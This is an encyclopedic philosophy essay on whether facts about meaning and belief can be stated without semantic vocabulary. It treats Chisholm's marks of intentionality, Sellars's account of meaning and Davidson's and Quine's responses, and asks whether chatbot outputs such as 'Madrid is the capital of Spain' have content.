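# Stating Facts About Meaning Without Semantic Vocabulary, and Attributing Intentionality to Machines

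## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In philosophy, intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something or representing it. A belief that it will rain has this property because it is about the weather. Names, maps and portraits have it too. Philosophers have long asked what intentionality consists in. From the 1950s on, many put this as a question about language, asking whether anyone can state the facts about what words mean and what people think without using words such as "means", "refers" and "believes". The same question now comes up for computer programs that write fluent prose.

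One example is the statement that "rot" means red in German. Another is the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which a chatbot produces after a user types a question about Spain's capital. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) opens its discussion with the second example.

The statement about "rot" is true, and something must make it true. The letters alone do not, because they are not red and in English they spell a word for decay. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that expressions on their own are only sounds, marks or gestures, which people could interpret in endlessly many ways. The chatbot's string raises a slightly different problem, because it does not mention meaning. It seems to be about a city and a country, and to have a content. The content of a sentence or state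 is whatever it represents, in this case that Madrid is the capital of Spain. What facts, if any, give the string that content?

Saying that "rot" means red because German speakers use it to refer to red things explains very little, since "refer" belongs to the same family of words as "means", "true of" and "represents". Philosophers call this family semantic vocabulary, or intentional vocabulary when they include words for attitudes, such as "believes", "expects" and "wants". What a statement of meaning does is also open to dispute. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), that "'Rot' means red" conveys that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English.

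The wish to explain meaning without semantic vocabulary comes largely from physicalism, the view that everything in the world is physical. If physicalism is true, aboutness cannot be a basic feature of the world like mass or charge, so some purely physical things must somehow come to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes Fred Dretske, who described the task as trying to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour".

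### Intentionality, intending and intensionality

A thought can be about something that does not exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, and Diogenes could look for an honest man in a city that had none, but nobody can sit in a chair that does not exist. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm used this contrast between "looks for" and "sits in" to work out a criterion for intentional sentences.

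Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the spelling, it has no special tie to intending. Intending to catch a train is about something, but so are believing, fearing and remembering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives examples ranging from regrets and perceptions to signposts.

Intensionality, with an s, is a logical feature of sentences. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus, so if "Hesperus is shining" is true, so is "Phosphorus is shining". But suppose Ava believes that Hesperus is shining and doesn't believe that Phosphorus is, because she thinks they are different planets. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is then true, but exchanging the names makes it false. A sentence is intensional if such an exchange can change whether it is true. Reports of belief are often intensional, so exchanging names looked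 like a good test for aboutness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples in both directions. A statement of natural law can become false when one predicate replaces another that happens to be true of the same things, though laws of nature are not about anything. Seeing is plausibly a state with an object, yet anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary saw Ajar, because "Ajar" was another name for Gary.

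Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He claimed that every mental phenomenon includes something as its object. In judgement, for example, something is affirmed or denied, and in love, something is loved. He also claimed that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this, and so intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical.

Later philosophers read into these claims the thesis that intentional vocabulary cannot be explained in other terms. Brentano did not hold that thesis, as Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*. In 1874, Brentano meant literally that the object exists in the mental act, and he used "physical phenomena" for appearances such as colours and sounds, not for the atoms and brains of a present-day physicalist. The thesis about vocabulary dates from the twentieth century and needs its own arguments.

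### What counts as stating a fact in other terms

How hard it is to state facts about meaning without semantic vocabulary depends on how much one asks of the word "state".

One could try to reduce a statement about meaning, such as "'Rot' means red in German", in two ways. The first is to find a sentence without semantic vocabulary that means the same thing, as "unmarried man" means the same as "bachelor". The second, less demanding way is to state a condition, also without semantic vocabulary, that guarantees that "rot" means red, whether or not it captures what people have in mind when they use the word "means". Physics gives such a condition for boiling in terms of molecules, although people knew what boiling was long before they knew about molecules. A reduction is more complete if the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

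The weakest demand is that nonsemantic facts fix the facts about meaning, even if nobody can write down how. Two situations alike in every nonsemantic respect then could not differ in what "rot" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up this relation, called supervenience, in the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The word "cannot" requires that such a difference be impossible, even if none ever occurs.

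In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis gives an example that has nothing to do with minds. A grid of a million pixels, each light or dark, forms a picture. The picture can have features that no single pixel has, such as symmetry. If the grid has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, symmetry about the vertical midline has a short definition in terms of pixels: for every row r and column c, the pixels at (r, c) and (r, 1001 − c) are both light or both dark.

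Containing a spiral also supervenes on the pixels, since two grids with exactly the same pixels lit cannot differ in whether they contain one. But "contains a spiral" cannot be translated into a description of pixels. Spirals can be thick, broken, lopsided or off-centre, and nobody gives the meaning of "spiral" by listing pixels. People understand the word without having heard of pixels, and they apply it to things that have none, such as seashells. A complete list of the spiral patterns would pick out the right pictures without telling anyone what the word means. The list would also be too long to write out, because the grid has 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

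We can still easily state a sufficient condition by describing, pixel by pixel, any one pattern that forms a spiral. Lewis concludes that the picture reduces to the pixels and that supervenience in such a case is reduction. Other philosophers reserve the word "reduction" for something more informative. Lewis and these philosophers all agree that reduction requires supervenience. Their disagreement over whether supervenience is enough for reduction is partly about what to call a reduction.

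In the pixel case, the only obstacle to a list is its length. Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), which brought supervenience into the philosophy of mind, gives an example in which no list or formula of any finite length would work. The example is a consistent formal language that can express a certain amount of arithmetic and describe its own sentences. If the language's interpretation is held fixed, two sentences with the same syntax cannot differ in truth, because they are the same sentence. Yet Alfred Tarski proved that no predicate of the language's syntax, however complex, applies to all and only its true sentences. Davidson warned against taking the analogy with the mental too far, since the relevant mental events may be finite in number and some long, uninstructive list might happen to fit them. But the example shows that even if nobody can define "means" in other words, other facts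 could still settle what everything means.

Supervenience also explains little by itself. Bennett (2025) points out in *Supervenience* that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because a fact that cannot vary at all cannot vary independently of the shirt. To explain why "rot" means red, we also need to know which facts make it so. There is some reason to hope for an answer. The features that supervene on the pixels number 2 to the power 2^1,000,000, and nearly all of them are too disorderly for anyone to notice or name. But Lewis argues that mental features must have some simplicity to find, because people are finite and still manage to keep track of them. The same holds for the meanings of words, since small children learn them.

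### Facts that might fix content

The non-semantic facts that might determine meaning fall into four kinds. The narrowest kind includes only outputs that someone has observed, such as the sounds a linguist has heard German speakers make or the text in a chatbot's log.

A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise, so no record of the system's behavior can capture all its dispositions. Lewis shows how to describe a disposition without assuming that the system has a mind. When a player kicks a ball to a teammate, the player's body moves in a way that would put the ball within the teammate's reach, given flat ground, normal gravity and a suitably placed ball. The same description would fit a mindless machine moving in free fall, provided it had some kind of foot.

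Inner organisation means the states inside a system and how they cause one another. A state's functional role is its pattern of links to inputs, other states and actions. In Lewis's theory, a word such as "belief" refers to whichever state typically occupies a certain causal role, which includes links to other mental states as well as to behaviour.

The remaining candidates lie in a system's history or surroundings. Bennett's example is a dollar bill. The arrangement of ink determines what shapes are on the paper, but whether it is a real dollar depends on who printed it and where. Content may also depend on facts of this kind. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear drinkable liquid in the rivers is not H2O but another compound, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water" and describe it just as people on Earth describe water. According to Putnam, their word is nevertheless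 about XYZ, because XYZ is what they have been dealing with. Philosophers who explain content by biological function appeal to history in another way. On their view, an organ's function depends on what natural selection favoured it for doing, not on what it is now disposed to do.

The claim that outputs alone can show what a system represents is therefore ambiguous, because "outputs" may mean those observed or those the system is disposed to produce. Suppose a log contains one question, about the capital of Spain, and one reply, "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A program that prints this sentence whatever anyone types would leave the same log as a program that prints the right capital for each country. The programs differ in how they would answer a question about France, even if nobody ever asks it. So the limits of the log are no objection to the view that dispositions fix content. The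 challenge to that view comes from cases in which systems share all their dispositions but differ in their internal workings or history.

Whichever kind of fact one favours, the description of it must not assume content without saying so. Saying "The chatbot answered the question correctly" already presupposes that its output is a true sentence about something. The neutral description is that certain characters appeared on a screen after certain others. Stone and Stojnić draw this contrast between the string, a row of characters, and the English sentence with the same spelling.

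### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and derived intentionality

What a sentence means can differ from what its producer means by it. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor wants a patient, Mary, to get her medication at six. The doctor looks at a watch that says four, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The doctor's words therefore direct the nurse to give Jane medication at seven, although the doctor meant Mary at six. Speaker meaning, on Paul Grice's 1957 account, rests on the speaker's intention to affect an audience, in the central cases by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

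Sentence meaning has two layers. An expression's standing meaning comes from the conventions of a language, but what it contributes on a particular occasion may depend on more than those conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "There is something in the boot", which is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. They hold that a speaker's intention has to determine which convention applies, while Stone and Stojnić deny that a sentence needs an intention behind it to be meaningful. Both sides can agree that whether a chatbot's sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain is a separate question from whether the chatbot means that.

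Philosophers also distinguish derived from original intentionality. A sign at a railway station can represent that the next train leaves at noon, but only because people designed it and read it that way. Its intentionality is derived, because it depends on a mind that gives the sign its meaning or uses it that way. Original intentionality does not depend on another mind in this way, and the usual example is a person's thought. Derived intentionality is still genuine, since the sign can be wrong about the train. Any theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, the capacity to represent things as being a way they are not. Some philosophers reject the sharp contrast between derived and original intentionality. Daniel Dennett does so on the ground that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

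"Rot" is a standard case of derived intentionality because it gets its aboutness from German speakers. The chatbot's string is harder to classify. The designers of a station sign decide what its messages will report, but, as Stone and Stojnić stress, no engineer decided that this chatbot should express this proposition in these words. If the string's aboutness is derived, it must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the readers or the wider community of English speakers.

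### How a language model produces text

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The program cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists by combining information from different positions in the text, using a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. The numbers computed between input and output are the model's activations. The program uses the last layer's output to compute a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, using the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). After "Madrid is the capital of", a well-trained model gives "Spain" most of the probability. The program then picks a token, often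 by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights come from training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers usually train a chatbot further to favour the kind of output that human raters prefer.

For such a program, observed outputs are unusually easy to distinguish from dispositions. The weights determine the probability of every possible next token after every text the model can take in, and these probabilities together are its disposition to produce text. A log records a few samples from them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible inputs of a hundred tokens each, so no log could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the model's inner organisation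 by running it and reading every activation, which is not possible with a brain, but the activations are not labelled with what, if anything, they represent. The model's history includes the text it was trained on, most of it written by people who used words like "Madrid" to talk about Madrid.

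## Chisholm's case that belief and meaning cannot be defined in nonintentional terms

Roderick Chisholm, who taught philosophy at Brown University, made the best-known argument that nobody can define "believes" or "means" without other intentional words. He gave an early version in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952) and a fuller one in *Perceiving*. The argument depends on a test for which sentences are intentional, and Chisholm looked for one in what the sentences do and do not imply.

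### Three marks of an intentional sentence

By Chisholm's first mark of intentionality, a simple sentence is intentional if it contains a name or description and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the expression applies to something or that it applies to nothing. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark because neither it nor its denial, "Diogenes did not look for an honest man", implies that there are honest men or that there are none. "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks the mark because it implies that there is a tub.

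The second mark extends the first from names to clauses. "James believes there are tigers in India" is intentional because neither it nor its denial settles whether there are tigers in India. "He is able to visit India" is not intentional because, although it leaves open whether he will go, its denial implies that he will not.

Neither mark covers knowing that something is so, since people can know only what is true. For verbs like "know," Chisholm added a third mark, which is that replacing a term with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Sentences with this feature are called intensional. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man. As Chisholm words them, each mark is enough by itself to make a sentence intentional, and he counts a compound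 sentence as intentional if any of its parts is.

He then restates Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. People can express everything they believe about nonpsychological matters without intentional sentences, but to describe believing, wanting, perceiving and the like, they must use either intentional sentences or terms they do not need for anything nonpsychological.

The clause about special terms prevents people from avoiding intentional sentences by coining new words. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, one could say "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which has none of the three marks. But "deer-inclusive" is a special term, since nobody needs it to describe nonpsychological things such as rocks or weather. A psychologist who speaks of a dog's "food-expectancy" is also using a special term, because, as Chisholm points out, the only way to explain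 it is probably to say that an animal has a food-expectancy if and only if it expects food.

People sometimes use intentional sentences about mindless things. One of Chisholm's examples is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He restates it as the claim that the register yields a slip marked 12 when someone presses the keys marked 7 and 5. This leaves out nothing that anyone seriously believed about the register. Similarly, a weapon "capable of causing the destruction of Boston" becomes a weapon that would destroy Boston if someone placed it suitably. He allows one exception, for comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons". The question is then whether sentences about James and his tigers can be replaced in the same way.

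### Defining meaning by what speakers say

One strategy was to explain thought in terms of language. A. J. Ayer suggested that believing there are unicorns partly consists in being disposed to utter sentences with words that refer to unicorns. But "In German, 'Einhorn' refers to unicorns" has the first mark of intentionality, since neither it nor its denial implies that unicorns exist or that they don't. Ayer's strategy therefore needs a nonintentional definition of "refers".

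Rudolf Carnap had published something close to one in 1955. He used "intension" for the condition a thing must meet for a predicate to apply to it. He proposed that a predicate's intension for a given speaker is the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to ascribe the predicate to it. Carnap did not define "ascribe", so Chisholm supplied a behavioural reading on which a speaker ascribes "Q" to an object if the speaker answers yes to the question "Q?" in the object's presence.

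For Karl, a German speaker, the definition should make "Hund" apply only to dogs. Suppose he mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when somebody asks "Hund?" The fox then meets the condition for Karl to ascribe "Hund" to it, so the definition falsely implies that his word "Hund" applies to a fox.

The definition still gives wrong results if it asks only what Karl says more often than not. Suppose this is the only fox he ever meets. The revised definition implies that his word "Fuchs" does not apply to it, although "Fuchs" is German for fox and Karl knows German. Or suppose he believes in unicorns and, the one time he thinks he sees one, he is looking at a horse. The definition then implies that his word "Einhorn" applies to the horse.

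Both cases depend on how few animals Karl has met. A definition based on what he would say about all the animals he might meet would avoid them, but it would still have trouble with mistakes he is disposed to make regularly. If he cannot tell wolves from dogs by sight, he will answer yes to "Hund?" for most wolves, even though he would take the answer back if he learned what they were. Later theories of content are attempts to specify which responses are mistaken without using the word "mistake".

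The natural repair is to define the intension as the condition that the speaker must *believe* an object fulfils. This gives the right result for Karl, who believes that the fox is a dog. But it puts "believes" into the definition of meaning, and Ayer planned to define belief in terms of meaning. Carnap conceded in a reply to Chisholm that the definition of "designates" should use "believes".

### Signs and bodily states

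Many psychologists and philosophers began instead with signs in general, such as a bell that a dog has learned to connect with food. If they could define "sign" nonintentionally, they might then use it to define perceiving and believing. They could not define a sign as something that causes an animal to expect a thing, or even to be ready for it or behave appropriately towards it. Those terms are intentional too, because a dog can be ready for food that never comes.

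The usual proposal treated a sign as a substitute stimulus. On this view, a bell is a sign of food for a dog if and only if it affects the dog in a way similar to how food would have. Chisholm asks how similar the effects must be. If the bell needs only *some* of the effects of food, every stimulus is a sign of every other, because all stimuli cause neural activity. If it must have *all* the effects of food, the dog has to try to eat the bell, as Charles Morris had noticed. If it must have effects that *only* food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

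The psychologist Charles Osgood's stricter version required the sign to produce part of the behaviour that the object produces, through a reaction that depends on an earlier association between the two. Chisholm replied that he had never seen the President of the United States, so by this definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive. We seem to pick out the relevant effects of the bell by saying that it makes the dog expect food, but the definition was supposed to avoid words like "expects".

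Hans Reichenbach similarly tried to define taking something to be a dog as being in a bodily state that a person is in whenever a dog stimulates his or her senses. Being alive is such a state, so on this definition everyone alive would always be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach answered that he meant all the neural properties that a person must have whenever a dog stimulates the senses. This removes the absurdity, but anyone whose senses are stimulated by a dog has all of those properties, so nobody could ever see a dog and fail to take it for one.

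Chisholm also considers requiring that the bodily state involved in taking something to be a dog be one that a person is in whenever a dog is the stimulus and cannot be in otherwise. He objects that nobody would then know whether anyone ever takes anything to be a dog. The requirement also makes it impossible to mistake a fox for a dog. One could easily identify the right state as the one a person is in when taking something to be a dog, but that uses the phrase that needs defining.

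### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm thought expectation was one of the simplest intentional phenomena and wrote that the hope of refuting Brentano lay there. Someone who expects a car to stop is in a state that the car's stopping would satisfy. This suggests that a person expects an event if and only if he or she is in a bodily state that the event, and nothing else, would fulfil, or that the event's failure to occur, and nothing else, would disrupt. "Fulfil" and "disrupt" then need nonintentional definitions, and psychology offered candidates such as reinforcement for "fulfil" and shock or surprise for "disrupt". Chisholm accepted that this might work for the dog and the bell.

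Chisholm did not think the definition would work for Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Suppose that Jones meets her but takes her for somebody else. The event he expected has occurred, but it may not fulfil his state. Or suppose that he meets a stranger, takes her for his aunt and feels no surprise. To exclude such cases, the definition must require Jones to perceive that his aunt is there or that she is not. It is not enough for light from his aunt to strike his eyes, since that also happens when he mistakes her for someone else.

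Even with "perceives" added, the definition fails if Jones is mistaken about where he is. If he is in the railway station but believes it is the bus terminal, meeting his aunt may surprise him, and not meeting her may be just what he expected. So the definition also needs a condition about his beliefs. If he visits briefly and does not care whether she is there, he may feel nothing either way, which suggests adding that he looks for her. Even then, he may find a chance to satisfy some stronger desire. One repair in the 1952 version, "provided Jones visits the station", contains no intentional words, but it is not enough, and the further repairs use "looks for", "perceives" and "believes".

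R. B. Braithwaite proposed, roughly, that people believe something if, on a relevant occasion, they will act in a way that tends to satisfy their desires if it is true and does not if it is false. Chisholm answered with the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls hoping to survive. They correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, but their action has not tended to satisfy that hope. Presumably they were wrong about something else. A definition that allowed for this would have to mention their other beliefs, and Braithwaite's already relies on their desires.

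### How strong the argument is

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Sentences about believing, expecting, taking and referring are intentional, or else use terms that have no nonpsychological use.
2. People can describe everything nonpsychological without such sentences or terms, apart from comparisons.
3. The nonintentional definitions of believing and the rest that people have proposed give wrong results, and repairing them brings back intentional words.
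4. If a correct nonintentional definition existed, these attempts would probably have come closer to it.

Therefore there is probably no such definition.

Chisholm's conclusion is only probable, because he tested a small number of definitions, most of them behaviourist and most from the 1940s and 1950s, and their failure cannot guarantee that the next attempt will fail. In 1952 he wrote only that "the presumption lies with the thesis of Brentano", and in *Perceiving* that the thesis has some justification until someone carries out the programmes of definition. He left open the possibility that some expectations of animals and infants can be described in nonintentional terms, and that someone might find a way to analyse human beliefs in terms of these expectations.

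Davidson proposed a common cause for the failures, which would strengthen the inductive case. Suppose someone says that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" to "Is there life on Mars?" His answer shows this only if he understands English, spoke intentionally and was responding to what the question meant. However one patches the definition, it needs a further mental condition. Davidson explained this by saying that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only in combination with further beliefs and desires, without limit. This fits Jones, whose expectation leads to surprise only if he has certain other beliefs and interests. Yet Davidson too said he could offer nothing that deserved to be called a proof.

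His explanation counts mainly against definitions that take one attitude at a time. Belief, desire and perception can instead be defined together. Such a definition describes a whole network of states, including how they cause one another and how they cause behaviour, and replaces each mental word with a variable, so that it begins "There are states x, y and z such that". Jones's other attitudes can then appear in the account of his expectation without circularity, because the account also identifies them by their places in the network. Lewis's theory that a belief is whatever occupies a certain causal role is of this kind, and Chisholm's examples do not refute it. Its defenders still have to say in nonintentional terms what makes one of these states an expectation about an aunt.

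Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, also criticizes the marks themselves, because statements of contingency have all three but are not about anyone's mind. "Contingent" here means neither necessary nor impossible. One example is "It is contingent that the fourth son of Socrates is born in Sparta". Socrates had no fourth son, but neither this sentence nor its denial implies that he had one or that he did not. Neither settles whether such a son is born in Sparta. A similar sentence shows the third mark. It is contingent that the number of planets in the Solar System is eight, but it is not contingent that eight is eight.

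Ciecierski also finds the reverse problem in "Caesar believed of Rome that it is situated on the Tiber". This sentence reports a belief but lacks the first and third marks, because it implies that Rome exists and stays true if another name for the city replaces "Rome". It does have the second mark, since neither the sentence nor its denial implies that Rome is on the Tiber. The example is therefore a weaker objection than the ones about contingency, because the sentence still counts as intentional if any one mark is enough.

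Chisholm knew of the difficulty with modal sentences, those about what is possible or necessary. In 1952 he listed "It is possible that it will rain" among the intentional sentences, along with the ethical statement "Virtue ought to be rewarded in Heaven", and left open whether analysis could remove them. Jaegwon Kim, a junior colleague who attended his seminars in the early 1960s, recalled that Chisholm brought a new definition of "intentional sentence" to every session and that the members could usually refute it. In his last proposal, a prefix such as "John believes that" is intentional if and only if adding it to any sentence produces a contingent sentence, one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. Ciecierski objects that "John knows that" fails this test, because nobody can know something impossible, so adding the prefix to an impossible sentence produces a necessarily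 false one.

Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, argues that the search for such tests confuses intensionality with intentionality, the mind's being about things. The first two marks test for intensionality and have no clear connection with intentionality. Niel calls the third mark artificial because Chisholm's only stated reason for it was that he needed it to count knowing and perceiving as intentional. Niel reports that James Cornman's *Intentionality and Intensionality* (1962) had already argued that intentional and intensional sentences are not the same class. Cornman concluded that "know" and "perceive" express mental activities but are not intentional. The marks do seem to fail as an account of aboutness, because someone who sees a horse has an experience of something, whatever follows from the sentence that reports it.

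Whether this ruins the argument depends on which thesis Chisholm was defending. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* distinguishes two that he stated in different places. The first is that all and only psychological sentences are intentional, and the sentences about contingency are counterexamples to it. The second, which is more plausible, is that no psychological intentional sentence is equivalent to a nonintentional one. Some of Chisholm's definitions undermine this second thesis by allowing a sentence to be intentional while its negation is not, so that one could apparently restate an intentional sentence by denying a nonintentional one. The article proposes a revision on which a sentence is intentional exactly when its negation is.

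However, recognizing that these definitions fail does not require a general test that separates "believes" from "possibly". Anyone can see that the definition of what "Hund" means reintroduces "believes".

As with truth and syntax in Davidson's formal language, even a proof that no definition exists would leave open whether nonintentional facts fix what people believe. Chisholm's examples do not rule out that they do, since none involves two people who are physically alike, with the same surroundings and history, but have different beliefs. When Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, his brain is presumably in a different state than if he had recognised the fox.

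However, the examples count against more than translation. Carnap's condition differs in meaning from "applies to dogs" and also picks out the wrong animals, so it would fail even as a discovery of what meaning is, comparable to physicists' discovery of what boiling is.

### Explaining reference by thought

Chisholm believed that the attempts to define thought by language failed because they had the order of explanation backwards. In his view, words refer to things only because people use them to do so. In *Perceiving* he quotes John Hospers, who compared the meaning of a sentence to the light of the moon, which comes from the sun. Chisholm defended this view in his letters to Sellars and worked it out in detail in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984). On this view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. According to Chisholm, most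 philosophers of language held the opposite, that people can think about horses only by using words, perhaps silently, that already refer to horses. He proposed to choose between the two orders by seeing which gives the simpler set of concepts.

Chisholm leaves three intentional notions undefined: attributing a property to something, considering it, and endeavouring to bring something about. Believing, in the basic case, is attributing a property to oneself. Beliefs about other things combine such self-attributions with actual relations to those things. Suppose that Bob is the only person who lives across the street from Ann, and Ann attributes to herself the property of living across the street from someone who is married. She has then indirectly attributed to Bob the property of being married, without using his name or any other word for him.

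In communication, a speaker makes an utterance intending the hearer to believe that the speaker has a certain thought, so that the hearer will have that thought too. The speaker expects this to work through the hearer's recognising the intention. A name designates Bob on a given occasion if it is the part of the utterance that the speaker intends to make Bob the object of the hearer's thought.

Chisholm grants that hearing the name causes the hearer to think of Bob, and that there can be a causal explanation of how this happens. But the explanation presupposes that the hearer can think of Bob, so in his view it is not a causal theory of what thinking of someone consists in.

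If Chisholm's definitions are right, one can explain reference in terms of thought, but it does not follow that no one can explain thought in other terms. A physicalist could accept every definition and still ask what it takes, physically, to attribute a property to oneself. Chisholm leaves attribution undefined. The simplicity of a system built on it is some reason to start there, but does not show that attribution has no further explanation.

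### Two conclusions from one thesis

W. V. Quine took up Chisholm's argument in section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960). He thought he could handle cases like Karl's fox by matching a word to patterns of sensory stimulation instead of to animals, since a fox that looks like a dog stimulates the eyes much as a dog would. But he thought stimulation does not determine which things a word refers to, and he connected Brentano's thesis with his own claim that translation is indeterminate. He therefore agreed with Chisholm that nobody can explain intentional vocabulary in other terms.

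Quine saw two ways to respond to the thesis. One could conclude that intentional idioms are indispensable and that there should be an independent science of intention, or, as Quine did, that the thesis shows "the baselessness of intentional idioms and the emptiness of a science of intention". Guillaume Fréchette, who quotes this passage, explains that Quine thought Brentano was wrong to infer from the indispensability of the idioms that mental objects and attitudes are indispensable too.

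Reports of people's beliefs are useful, and Quine saw no practical way to do without them. He compared reporting a belief to acting, because the reporter imagines being in the other person's state of mind and says what would then be natural to say. But for describing what reality is ultimately like, he allowed only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms.

Irreducibility alone does not support Quine's conclusion over Chisholm's, because Quine also needs the premise that whatever this restricted vocabulary cannot express is not part of reality. Chisholm could reply that people are more certain that they have beliefs than that this premise is true. Davidson took a position between the two. He accepted that neither definitions nor strict laws connect mental terms with physical ones, but he held that every mental event is a physical event that also has a mental description. If he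 was right, physicalists can accept that beliefs exist without the definition that Chisholm thought impossible.

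## What a statement of meaning asserts and what it only implies

Chisholm and the behaviourists both assumed that "'Rot' means red" is a description. If it describes what German speakers do, "means" should be definable in behavioural terms, but Chisholm's examples suggest that it isn't. If it describes a relation between the word and people's thoughts, it leaves unexplained how those thoughts can be about anything. Sellars rejected both options and held that a person who says that "rot" means red conveys, but does not assert, information about how German speakers use the word.

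Sellars was a conciliatory physicalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* quotes his ambition to find a "naturalistic realism which would 'save the appearances'". He therefore kept statements like "'Rot' means red" and counted many of them as true, without adding a special relation of meaning to the relations that physics describes.

### Conveying and asserting

The example in *Mind, Meaning, and Behavior* (1952) is "Jones's utterances of 'es regnet' mean it is raining". Suppose Clara says this to a friend who knows no German. The friend can infer that Jones tends to say "es regnet" when he sees rain, and that he will take it back if he finds the water came from a sprinkler. But no list of Jones's habits would translate what Clara said. In Sellars's terms, her statement conveys information about how Jones uses the words without asserting it.

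He compared this to "x is here", said by someone at a place s. A hearer who knows where the speaker is can infer that x is at s, but "x is here" does not mean the same as "x is at s". A woman who wakes up in a strange house with her cat on the bed can truly say "The cat is here" without knowing where she is. In another house, the same words would convey that the cat was in that house. Similarly, Clara's friend can work out how Jones uses "es regnet" only by knowing how Clara uses "it is raining".

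The comparison shows that a sentence can reliably convey information about behaviour without meaning the same as a description of behaviour. So the lack of a behavioural synonym for "means" does not prove that meaning involves something beyond behaviour. But this answers only part of Chisholm's case, because Carnap's definition also gave the wrong result about Karl and the fox. Sellars needed a better account of use to avoid that result.

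The word "here" may also be a poor example of conveying. According to David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989), now the standard account of such words, "here" contributes the place of utterance to what the speaker asserts. On this account, the woman asserted of the house that the cat is in it, although she could not name the house. The example would then show that sentences with different meanings can assert the same thing, which is not what Sellars wanted it to show.

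A clearer case of conveying is a man who says "It is raining" and gives his hearers reason to think he believes it. He has not asserted that he believes it, and anyone can coherently suppose that it is raining and that he does not believe it is. But it seems incoherent to suppose that "rot" means red in German and that German speakers have always used it exactly as English speakers use "green". Meaning appears to be more tightly connected to use than a remark about the weather is to the speaker's beliefs, which is a reason to think that statements of meaning do assert something about use, though not in behavioural terms. Sellars's own account had moved in this direction by the 1970s.

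### The role of a word in a language

Sellars returned to the subject in his 1956 London lectures, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. "'Rot' means red" looks like "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which relates two places. But if it related "rot" to redness, then "'Und' means and", which has the same form, would have to relate "und" to something like Conjunction, an abstract object that few people would otherwise have believed in.

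In his view, neither sentence reports a relation. The speaker mentions the German word and uses the English one in an unusual way, as a sample. A hearer who knows how to use "red" can then tell that "rot" has the same role in German. That role includes reporting what one sees, whereas "und" is a logical connective. The two statements therefore convey very different information, even though "means" has the same sense in both.

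In 1952 the information was about one speaker's use of some words. By 1956 it was about a word's role in the language of a community. This helps with Karl's case, because his saying "Hund" to a fox can be a mistake by the standards of German even if he would say it to every such fox. Sellars doesn't need the information to be about thoughts behind the words in either version, and the story that ends his 1956 essay depends on this.

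### Jones invents thoughts

Sellars imagines a community whose language describes only public objects, their observable properties and what they would do in various circumstances. He calls the language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had explained much talk about the mind in terms of dispositions to behave. Its speakers also have semantic vocabulary, so they can say that an utterance is true or that it means the river is rising, but they have no words for inner episodes of thinking.

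When a woman says "The river is rising, so I'll move the goats" and then moves them, her neighbours understand what she is doing. If she moves the goats in silence, they have no such explanation. A genius called Jones proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker, and that the earlier stages are like speech. When the woman acts in silence, the earlier stages occur without the utterance. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts.

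Jones models thoughts on speech, as physicists modelled gas molecules on colliding balls. The physicists had to add that molecules, unlike balls, have no colour, and Jones has to add that thoughts involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. He keeps the semantic character of speech, so an inner episode can mean that the river is rising, as an utterance can. He does not say what thoughts are made of, and they may turn out to be events in the brain.

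At first the villagers apply the theory to each other, based on behaviour. Then they learn to apply it to themselves, until Dick can say "I am thinking that the river is rising" without first observing what he does, and his reports mostly agree with his neighbours' evidence. People now use a word that Jones introduced to explain behaviour to report their own thoughts. People seem to know their thoughts directly, and Sellars wanted to show that they could do so even if their concept of a thought came from a theory.

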